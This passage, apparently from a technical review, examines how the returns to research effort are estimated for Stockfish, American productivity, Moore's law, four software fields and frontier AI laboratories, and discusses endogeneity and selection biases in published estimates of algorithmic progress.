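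Short records also bias the estimate. A lucky year raises A in every later year, so log A is related to past values of u even though it is unrelated to the current one. Least squares compares each year's A with its average over the whole record, and that average includes the effects of all the lucky and unlucky years. The *Lecture Notes* similarly explain that comparing each firm with its own average requires inputs that are unrelated to the errors in every period, a condition called strict exogeneity. The resulting bias shrinks as the record grows, but annual data on AI cover only a few years.

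Opportunity biases the estimate only if laboratories or investors could see it when they made their decisions, and more data will not remove this bias. The *Lecture Notes* give the example of a farmer who knows the usual weather before choosing inputs but not how the coming season will differ from it. Only the part the farmer knows causes bias. Research also involves a lot of luck that nobody foresees. If people could foresee only half the variance of u in the running example, δ would fall from 0.4 to 0.22 and the estimated λ from 0.8 to 0.62. Similarly, a laboratory that has to order an input two years ahead can base the order only on opportunities visible at that time.

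The assumption that u does not persist is doubtful for AI. A technique such as the transformer can keep progress easy for years. A rises quickly during those years, so log A becomes positively correlated with u. Suppose u tends to be 0.1 higher when log A is one unit higher. Even with ψ at zero, the estimated β would be 0.4 instead of 0.5, because easy progress offsets some of the difficulty that comes with a higher A. The estimated λ would still be correct, but the estimated r would be 1.0 instead of 0.8.

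If laboratories also respond to opportunity, this error combines with the one from δ. An instrument for research effort that is unrelated to A and u could still recover λ, but it would not correct β, so r would remain wrong. Comparing each laboratory with its own average does not solve the problem either, since this removes only the part of opportunity that never changes. To estimate r, an analyst therefore needs both an event that changes effort and a way to learn how difficult progress becomes as A rises.

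### The growth ratio

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input. It doesn't require a regression, but it has the same problems. If input follows A exactly, so that log I = φ log A plus a constant, this ratio equals 1/φ whatever the values of λ and β. It then measures how investors respond to progress.

The ratio does equal r if growth is steady and nothing except research drives A. Allowing the growth rate of A and θ to change gives a more general result:

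growth of A / growth of I = r + (growth of θ − growth of A's growth rate) / (β × growth of I)

All the growth rates in this formula are logarithmic. The ratio is too high if progress is slowing down and too low if progress is speeding up. The ratio is also too high if θ is rising, which means progress is getting easier for reasons other than research input.

Suppose r is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, with λ and β as before. Input follows A exactly, so the ratio is 2, far above the true r. The growth rate of A would fall by 19 percent each time A doubled, which would be a sign that something is wrong. Analysts of AI would have trouble seeing this slowdown, because published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ too much to show changes from one year to the next.

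Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio can be close to r without steady growth if λ is large and research input keeps rising. For a given r, a large λ means a large β, so the growth rate adjusts quickly to any change in input. But their result takes the path of research input as given, so it does not cover investment that responds to progress. When λ is small, the ratio can be far from r. For the chess program Stockfish, the ratio is almost three times the value they obtained by fitting the law of motion to the data.

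Steady growth does not guarantee a correct answer either. If β is 0.5, the tripling of both efficiency and research input in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues fits a true r of 0.8 with θ rising by about 12 percent a year equally as well as a true r of 1.2 with θ falling by about 10 percent a year. Changes of this size are plausible because ever larger training runs may have made some algorithms more valuable, and the two growth rates alone cannot rule them out.

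In the extreme case, A triples every year regardless of research, and staff numbers triple in response. The ratio would still be 1, although the true r would be 0. A regression that included log A could reveal the mistake, but only if staff numbers sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to progress.

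## Estimates from historical time series

### The Stockfish chess engine

A regression can separate λ from β only if research input sometimes departs from the trend in efficiency, and few technologies have records detailed enough to show such departures. Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013, is an exception. Epoch AI trusts its estimate of r for Stockfish more than its estimates for other kinds of software because the Stockfish data are much better.

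Erdil and colleagues measured Stockfish's efficiency using its Elo rating, which scores chess players by their results. Doubling the program's computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so they treated an update worth 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 observations of A. For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes to Stockfish.

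They then fitted a version of the Jones law of motion with random variation in progress. This version allows for sudden jumps, because Stockfish's efficiency rose sharply in 2020 when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The estimates were 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β, which makes r 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is little more than one standard error away, so we can't tell from the data whether r is above or below 1.

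The evidence that testing affects progress at all is stronger, but not overwhelming. If λ were zero, there would be about a 0.4 percent chance of an improvement in fit as large as the one Erdil and colleagues found. They also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and compared how well the two versions predicted the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the version with λ free, which they call a slight advantage. They had chosen the 80 percent cut-off so that the jump of 2020 fell in the first part. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version gave the jump a higher probability.

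The growth ratio is very different. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. Under the fitted values of λ and β, increasing difficulty would cut the growth rate by about 26 percent a year because efficiency was rising so fast, and the extra tests would restore only about 9 percent. Progress should therefore have been slowing considerably, which makes the growth ratio too high.

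These estimates assume that the number of tests did not depend on how promising the next changes looked. Erdil and colleagues warn that if it did, even their finding that testing matters could be wrong, and they had no usable instrument to check. The computer time that volunteers lend to Fishtest lets developers run more tests, but it may not be a valid instrument because people may lend their machines because Stockfish is improving quickly.

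The neural network of 2020 illustrates how a promising idea could lead to more testing. Once developers saw that a network judged positions better than hand-written rules, they had many new things to try, such as larger networks and different training data. Each attempt needed testing, so the number of tests may have risen just as improvements became easier to find. A regression would then overstate the effect of testing, because the gains would have come largely from the new idea. Erdil and colleagues did not examine whether this happened.

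The size of the error would depend on when developers became enthusiastic. If testing increased only after the network's release, the model would attribute the jump to luck and misattribute only the later gains. If developers tested the network heavily before its release, the jump would also count as evidence that testing is productive.

The number of tests could depend on the size of the improvements still available, even if developers always worked equally hard. Confirming a small improvement takes more games than confirming a large one, so with a fixed number of computers, developers would complete fewer tests a day once only small improvements remained. The data would then appear to show low effort in periods of slow progress.

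The error formulas from the two-equation model give a rough idea of how much this could matter. This calculation uses a φ of 0.42, the growth rate of testing divided by that of efficiency. If half of the estimated λ came from developers testing more when progress was easy, the true λ would be about 0.2 and the true r about 0.5. If developers instead tested more when progress was hard, an equal and opposite error would put the true r at about 1.05. Either error would matter for an estimate this close to 1.

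### American productivity

Estimates for the American economy have a problem even before reverse causality is considered. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. They measured research effort as investment in intellectual property divided by an estimate of researchers' wages. Assuming λ was 1, they found an r of about 0.32.

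Erdil and colleagues used the same data for 1948 to 2014 but also estimated λ. Their best estimate of r was 0.245, with a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42. The standard error of λ was about 0.8, because effort and productivity had risen almost in lockstep. They could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six produced a negative λ, which would mean that research slows progress.

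If we assume that λ is positive, r looks much more certain. The median of the remaining refits is 0.251, with a standard error of only 0.056. But most of this precision comes from the two trends. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, a ratio of 0.27, and any model in which research drives productivity will give an r close to that. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data give no particular support to the idea that more researchers raised American productivity. Most economists probably believe that they did, but this belief needs other evidence.

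An instrument would make the estimate of λ noisier, and noise is already the main problem. Research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so only about 5 percent of the variation in research effort is independent of productivity. A regression has to estimate λ from that 5 percent, and an instrument would use only part of it. If the instrument accounted for a quarter of the independent variation, the standard error of λ would double to about 1.6, which is larger than the estimate.

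Erdil and colleagues therefore regard endogeneity as a serious problem only for their chess result. This is reasonable for λ, but less so for the r estimate of 0.25, which people can still use if they assume λ is positive. Higher productivity probably caused some of the growth in research effort, because a richer economy can afford more research. The estimate of r is right only if nothing other than research changed how fast productivity grew for a given effort. Better education or freer trade over those decades would violate that assumption.

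### Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that maintaining this pace roughly four decades later took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, a growth ratio of about 5.

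Suppose chip makers treated Moore's law as a target and hired as many researchers as it took to meet it. If λ were 0.4, they would need about 30 percent more researchers to stay on schedule in a year when progress would otherwise be 10 percent slower. A regression would estimate λ as zero however much the researchers contributed, because the growth rate would never change. This is an extreme case of a negative ψ.

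The growth ratio works much better in this situation. If companies hire exactly as many researchers as the target requires, the growth in their staff shows how quickly the work is getting harder, and the ratio equals r as long as θ has no trend. But the record would look the same if chip makers had hired more researchers because they were selling more chips, while density kept doubling for other reasons. The ratio of 5 would then reflect the companies' hiring rather than the returns to research. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst would have to check whether density fell behind in years when an unrelated event, such as a credit squeeze, kept companies from hiring the researchers they needed.

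Alexey Guzey and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021. According to Erdil and colleagues, the objection was that Bloom and colleagues' findings do not hold under reasonable changes to the measure of research input, especially for Moore's law. Deciding whose work to count is hard because chip density also depends on advances in materials, optics and manufacturing equipment. Bloom and colleagues had acknowledged this kind of difficulty. They left out the falling price of light, for example, because they could not construct a series covering all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

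The objection affects the size of r more than whether it exceeds 1. If the relevant research effort had grown sixfold instead of 18-fold, the growth ratio would be about 8. If it had grown 50-fold, the ratio would still be about 3.5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites similar values from earlier work by Davidson. The cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware in general, and about five times for the chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high.

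Erdil and colleagues find Guzey's criticism more persuasive because they failed to find a statistical link between research input and American productivity. In their view, an input measure should at least fit the data better than the assumption that research has no effect, and many measures do not. No measure can pass this test on a record like that of Moore's law if companies really did hire as many researchers as they needed to meet a target growth rate, because the growth rate would then be steady, with no variation for research effort to explain. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a measure where companies hire this way.

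### Author counts in four fields of software

For most software, nobody has a detailed record of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for each of four fields. These were computer vision (recognising images), reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (finding the best plan subject to fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given number of lorries). In reinforcement learning, efficiency was measured by how little experience the system needs.

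They measured research input by the number of different authors who had published on each subject, according to the publication database OpenAlex. The table shows their results and the annual growth in authors that their figures imply.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Implied growth in authors per year | Growth ratio | Estimated r (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
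| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

A single growth rate cannot determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it to fit the data. Their starting range for r had a 90 percent interval from about 0.03 to 37. One observation per field narrowed it considerably, partly because their starting assumptions made steady growth in both efficiency and effort the typical outcome. The estimates are therefore closely related to the growth ratios beside them. The intervals also assume that the model and the author counts are correct, so they don't include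 uncertainty about the direction of causation.

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the efficiency figure behind that estimate is rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a study's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Author counts depend on a field's popularity in several ways. Most obviously, researchers and students move into a field because it is doing well. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to beat older methods of image recognition around 2012, which gave people good reason to join the field. If progress would have been just as fast without most of the newcomers, the growth ratio of 1.45 would mainly measure how strongly academics respond to success.

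Fashion also changes what researchers call their work. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted researchers whose papers OpenAlex had labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Someone who had worked on image recognition for 20 years would be counted only after switching to neural networks. The count could therefore nearly double each year while the number of people studying vision grew much more slowly. If research effort actually grew 40 percent a year, the growth ratio would be about 2.7.

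Newcomers may also contribute less than existing researchers. Many papers in a fashionable field apply an existing method to a new problem, such as spotting diseased crops, without making the method more efficient. Ekerdt and Wu, whom Erdil and colleagues cite, argue that an additional researcher may be less productive than the average one. Counting authors would then overstate the growth in effective research, and the estimate of r would be too low.

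The opposite happens when researchers leave universities for companies that publish little. They drop out of the count but keep doing research, so measured effort grows more slowly than actual effort and r is overestimated. This could matter in linear programming, where companies sell solvers and have good reason to keep their methods secret, and it could increasingly matter in AI.

These estimates are causal only if the number of authors grew as fast as useful research and nothing else, such as cheaper chips, made progress easier. Neither condition seems likely to hold for computer vision or reinforcement learning in the 2010s. The two older fields had smaller booms, which distorted their author counts less, but those counts grew by less than 10 percent a year, so small errors in that rate change r a lot. If the number of researchers working on SAT solvers had grown by 12 percent a year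 instead of 9, the growth ratio would fall from about 4.2 to about 3.1.

### Frontier AI

Estimates for the leading AI laboratories build largely on the same figures. Forethought took its central value of 1.4 for computer vision from Erdil and colleagues and gave it more weight than their results for other software. It also mentioned a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that suggested a value at least as high for large language models.

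Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two definitions agree if effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, but they can differ after a sudden expansion. If a laboratory employs 100 researchers for ten years and 200 in the eleventh, its current effort doubles in that last year, but its cumulative effort rises by only 20 percent.

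As a further check, Forethought looked at algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on problems with large amounts of data. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought rightly advises great caution with this figure. Nearly half of the families hardly improved at all, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year, so the same growth in programmers would imply an r of about zero for some algorithms and above 10 for others. Programming jobs and degrees also depend on demand for software, which has little to do with how many people are trying to improve a particular algorithm.

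Forethought then made two upward adjustments. The computer vision estimates cover only training efficiency, but developers also find ways to run models faster and to improve them after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or connecting them to other software. Forethought thought these improvements might as much as double r. It suggested that new capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture, could plausibly double it again. Applied in full, the two adjustments would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6, but Forethought settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

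Both adjustments increase measured progress but leave measured effort unchanged. This is correct only if total research effort, including work on fine-tuning and new capabilities, grew no faster than the author counts. Laboratories have added many people and chips for this kind of work, so true effort may well have grown faster, in which case the upward adjustment should be smaller.

The last adjustment, by contrast, lowers r. Researchers had a growing supply of chips during the years these estimates cover, and Forethought asked what r would be if the supply stopped growing. Laboratories could then run fewer large experiments, and researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of training had offered. But more efficient algorithms reduce the computation an experiment needs, and researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties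 of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Forethought weighed these arguments and lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2.

This last step accounts for cheaper chips increasing both effort and progress, but none of the adjustments accounts for researchers moving into AI because it was advancing quickly. The range is a causal estimate only if the growth in computer vision authors reflects the effort needed to produce the progress and Forethought's three adjustments are about right. Forethought acknowledges that the adjustments are informed guesses.

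Later work adds little independent evidence. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge that both their study and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the estimates of Erdil and colleagues, so similar values of r in all three are not three separate results. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. They consider the available measures of research input and output very imperfect.

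In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated a growth ratio of 1 using data on the laboratories themselves. They divided the logarithmic growth rate of pretraining efficiency, ln 3, by that of research input, also ln 3. They took both staff and experimental compute to triple each year, so they did not need to know how the laboratories divide their spending between the two, since any weighted average of two equal growth rates is the same.

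The equal rates result from rounding, and the figure for experimental compute is based on all the world's chips, including those used to serve customers. If staff instead doubled each year, experimental compute grew 3.3-fold and salaries made up a third of research costs, research input would grow about 2.8-fold a year. The ratio would then be 0.9 if efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, 1.1 if it tripled and 2.2 if it improved tenfold. Published estimates support each of these efficiency rates for either part or all of the training process.

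The calculation also combines data from different periods. The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, while the staff figures cover 2023 to 2025, so the calculation divides earlier progress by later growth in effort. If progress up to 2023 persuaded investors to fund the later expansion, the ratio partly measures how investors responded to AI progress. The calculation is also valid only if the pace of progress stayed the same, and Cunningham and colleagues plan to measure r without this assumption in future work.

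Even for 2012 to 2023, the efficiency estimate is uncertain. Forethought gives a 95 percent interval from a doubling every 5 months to one every 14 months. With research input tripling each year, that range alone allows a ratio from about 0.5 to 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues also left out the computation that laboratories use to run their own models for research, because they had no figures for its share of spending. This omission could matter a good deal. If a laboratory's use of models for research grew 100-fold in six months and averaged 5 percent of its research spending, total research input would grow about 2.1-fold instead of 1.7-fold. With efficiency still tripling each year, the ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.7. The ratio could fall this way without any change in the returns to research, if better models led the laboratory to put more computation into research and the resulting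 gains in efficiency had not yet arrived.

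## Estimates from laboratories' choices of compute and staff

Managers at an AI laboratory usually know more about a project's prospects than an outside analyst does, and use that knowledge when deciding how many chips and researchers to give it. An analyst who ignores this can misjudge both effort and progress. But the managers' choices are also evidence about the project's prospects, because they partly reflect what the managers know.

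### Hidden quality in the measure of efficiency

The growth ratio for frontier AI relies on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper's data covered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and included each model's publication date, number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), amount of training data and loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text).

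These records do not include efficiency, so Ho and colleagues had to infer it. Larger models and more data reduce loss in a fairly predictable way, known as a scaling law. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of data worth a fixed percentage more every year. They then compared how much loss fell over time with how much it fell with more resources. A year of better algorithms lowered loss about as much as using 2.7 times the training compute, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. This means the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

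The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025. The differences matter because laboratories choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms perform in smaller experiments. His model, simplified to training data alone, is

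log loss = constant − b log D − c × year − bq

D is the amount of training data, and q is how good a laboratory's algorithms are compared with the average at the time. The analyst cannot observe q. The coefficient b measures how much loss falls as data increases, and c is the yearly reduction in loss from general algorithmic progress. The rate of progress is c/b, the increase in data that would reduce loss as much as a year of general algorithmic progress.

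If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, so b is too high. Because datasets grew over the period, it also attributes too much of the long-run improvement to data and too little to the passage of time, so c is too low. Both errors make progress look slower than it was. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, progress looks faster than it was, provided this tendency is not too strong.

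Whitfill suggests that q and log D could be positively correlated, because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, or negatively correlated, because a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge training run. To see how much this could matter, he ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates but invented values for q. When true progress was 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 made it look like 93 percent. He warns that these figures depend heavily on how much he assumed algorithms vary.

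One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated progress. They estimate b at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put it at around 0.37. If b were their only error, they would have overstated progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that high and low values of b are hard to tell apart in the range of training compute where most of their models fall.

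Whitfill's formulas also imply that selection can't account for the whole gap. If selection made b too low by 0.33, it also made c too high by 0.33 times the yearly growth in log D. His simulation results imply that this growth was about 0.95, or 2.6-fold a year, so c would be too high by about 0.31. But Ho and colleagues estimated c for data at only 0.036, so the true c would be well below zero, meaning that algorithms got worse every year.

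Much less selection could still be serious. If the true b were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the true c would be about 0.017, and estimated progress in the use of data would fall from about 2.5-fold a year to 1.3-fold. Correcting an error of that size in overall efficiency would reduce a growth ratio of 1 to about 0.3.

Giving more resources to promising work can therefore make research look more or less productive, depending on the method. In a regression of progress on effort, it makes the estimate of λ too high. In Ho and colleagues' method, it makes the estimated growth of A too low, which also makes the growth ratio too low.

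An analyst can avoid estimating b by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a very wide range of estimates from such comparisons. Ho and colleagues also tried this and found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another language model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. These comparisons still depend on which models developers chose to train and describe publicly. Whitfill's preferred remedies are to assign compute or algorithms at random, or to find an instrument that changes compute but not the quality of algorithms.

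### Algorithms that suit large training runs

Computing budgets also affect measured efficiency because some algorithms save more computation at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain over about a decade implied by Ho and colleagues' work. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

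Most of the missing gain seems to come from the size of training runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Better advice on dividing computation between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of their estimated 3,360-fold total gain.

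Investment can raise measured efficiency without any new research. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. These models become about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. If a laboratory tripled its research input each year and discovered nothing, an analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would calculate a growth ratio r of about 0.44, although the true value would be zero.

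The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is about a million times the computation at which the fitted curves begin. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the factor of 352 considerably, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain part of the difference.

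Cunningham and colleagues find the evidence of a bias toward large scale conclusive. They illustrate an extreme case with the equation

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two values. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A doubles capability, but any further improvement in algorithms is useless until T grows. An analyst who divides capability by compute to measure efficiency would then find it rising exactly as fast as compute.

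However, this bias may itself be a response to growing compute, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest. A laboratory without enough chips for a huge training run could not test methods that need one. If chips stayed scarce, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't show how well this would work, because they test only algorithms that developers actually looked for. If researchers can change direction easily, progress on a fixed stock of chips could be faster than these experiments suggest. If they can't, most of the progress attributed to research in the historical record required growth in compute.

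### What relative prices can show

Laboratories' responses to prices may reveal how easily they can replace researchers with chips. Whitfill and Wu study this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. Their main regressions have 27 company-year observations, although the periods they list cover only 25 company-years.

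They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, companies can replace staff with chips fairly easily. If it is below 1, each needs the other, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. Their first equation is

log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ log(wage / price of compute)

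This equation needs no data on progress. Whitfill and Wu assume that a company first decides how much research to do and then finds the cheapest mix of staff and chips for it. If a new technique makes both staff and chips 20 percent more productive, the company may want more of both, but it has no reason to change the mix. The response to opportunity, ψ, therefore does not bias σ.

The bias returns if a technique favours one of the inputs. When researchers learned that very large models worked well, chips became more useful relative to staff while also getting cheaper. The regression would attribute the whole shift toward chips to their price, which would make the estimate of σ too high.

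The second equation adds training compute as an explanatory variable. The rationale is that researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the leading ones, so the useful input is the number of such experiments they can run. Each experiment needs more chips as the leading models grow. The table shows the estimates of σ from both equations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | First equation (compute) | Second equation (frontier experiments) |
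|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but none of the negative estimates is significantly different from zero. Whitfill and Wu consider the results qualitatively similar in all their checks, which is fair for the second equation. In the first, however, σ falls below 1 when they calculate compute prices differently, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

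The instrument adds little reassurance. Most of the change in relative prices came from the falling price of compute, which local wages do not affect. Local wages may predict the price ratio mainly because both rose over the decade. If so, the instrument also reflects everything else that changed in that period.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate mentioned earlier, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, suggests a far higher fraction, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong fraction would affect σ if the true fraction changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

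The assumption causes a deeper problem in the second equation, where training compute is now on both sides because the outcome is calculated from it. The coefficient on training compute is unconstrained, so the training compute on the two sides cancels out. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies had fewer employees when relative wages were higher, at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong, since it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

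This also weakens one of their arguments against the first equation, which is that adding training compute should not change the estimate of σ if the equation is correct. Adding a variable that is part of the outcome can change the estimate even when the equation is correct.

Another possible objection is that companies bought compute to earn revenue rather than to do research. This would not matter in Whitfill and Wu's model, where companies decide separately how much compute to use for training and for serving customers, but their data do not separate these decisions. Suppose σ is really 1 and wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. Research compute per employee should then also rise tenfold. If training compute per employee instead rises thirtyfold because larger models sell better, the estimated σ will be about 1.5.

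If the revenue motive had inflated σ, we might expect higher estimates in recent years, when AI companies had more customers. The estimate for 2020 onwards is lower than the one for the whole period, but it is too imprecise to rule out this bias. A sample ending in 2022, before ChatGPT had brought in much revenue, would be a better check.

Stockpiling is less of a problem for the quantities, because unused chips do not count as training compute, but it could still distort the prices. A company with idle chips can run another experiment for little more than the cost of electricity, so the market rental price would overstate its cost of compute. The rental price would understate the cost for a company that can't get enough chips. Wages can similarly understate the cost of staff at a fast-growing laboratory, which also has to spend time recruiting and training each new employee.

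Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They point to the poor data and say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, which is where the two equations differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study as a reason to think that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back AI progress. But its model omits that possibility, and the paper leaves to future research a full treatment of how companies divide compute among its uses.

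Spending data could help decide between the two equations. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the ratio of spending on research compute to spending on staff would triple with a σ of 2.58 and halve with a σ of zero.

### Spending shares

A company's budget can also show how much each input contributes to research, even without any change in prices. Suppose a company wants to produce a given research input I as cheaply as possible. The argument then takes three lines:

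1. The last dollar spent on each input must add the same amount of research, m, so one more unit of an input adds m × its price.
2. The elasticity of I with respect to an input is what one more unit adds, times the amount used, divided by I. This equals m × spending on that input / I.
3. If doubling every input doubles I, the elasticities add up to 1, so m × total spending / I = 1, and each elasticity equals the input's share of total spending.

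If the company spent more on chips than this rule implies, it could get more research for the same money by moving a dollar from chips to staff. The assumption in the third line is harmless because I is only an index. If doubling staff and chips doesn't double the pace of progress, λ accounts for the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share applies to research as a whole, 10 percent more staff with the same number of chips would raise research input by about 3.3 percent. With a λ of 0.4, the growth rate of A would rise by about 1.3 percent.

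This approach needs no historical series and no instrument. It also avoids the bias from opportunity, at least if opportunity makes all inputs more productive in the same proportion. Managers' private knowledge helps, because the method relies on them to know which inputs are most productive.

The method also relies on companies being right about how much each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when companies do not minimize costs, the shares reflect only what managers believe about each input. AI developers have shared a mistaken belief before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models rather than more training data. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had close to the recommended balance. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should get a much larger share. Ho and colleagues calculate that a model of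 PaLM's size could have reached the same loss with about a quarter of the compute with the better balance. Developers could test this trade-off in fairly cheap experiments, but the trade-off between researchers and chips is much harder to test.

Even managers who judge the trade-off correctly may not be able to act on it. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on staff and the rest on chips, and would pay twice the market price for more chips but cannot get them. Valued at that higher price, chips account for 80 percent of research input, not 67 percent. Adding 10 percent more staff would raise research input by only 2 percent.

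Such errors have much less effect on the estimated growth of total research input. If staff doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold each year, as in the earlier calculation, correcting the shares raises the estimate only from about 2.8-fold to 3.0-fold.

The shares can also change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues apply the argument to the computation that laboratories use to run their own models for research. On their assumptions, each additional ECI point raises research input by a percentage equal to 0.15 to 0.3 times the percentage of research spending that goes to this computation. A share of 5 percent would give an increase of about 0.75 to 1.5 percent per point. After the 100-fold rise at OpenAI, however, a share measured six months earlier would have been useless. The rise also suggests that the company had been using its models too little, so the earlier share would have understated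 what they could contribute.

A survey could avoid some of these difficulties. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers might still be wrong, but their answers would not depend on market prices or chip shortages.

Spending shares show how to combine staff and chips into one measure of research input, but not how much progress that input produces, so they alone cannot determine λ, β or r. An analyst could extend the argument to λ by assuming that a company also chooses its total research budget to maximize profit. If the company spends $10 billion a year on research and values the resulting progress at $25 billion, λ would be 0.4. But that value depends on how investors and customers respond to the progress, and companies do not publish it.

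### Investment as a signal of opportunity

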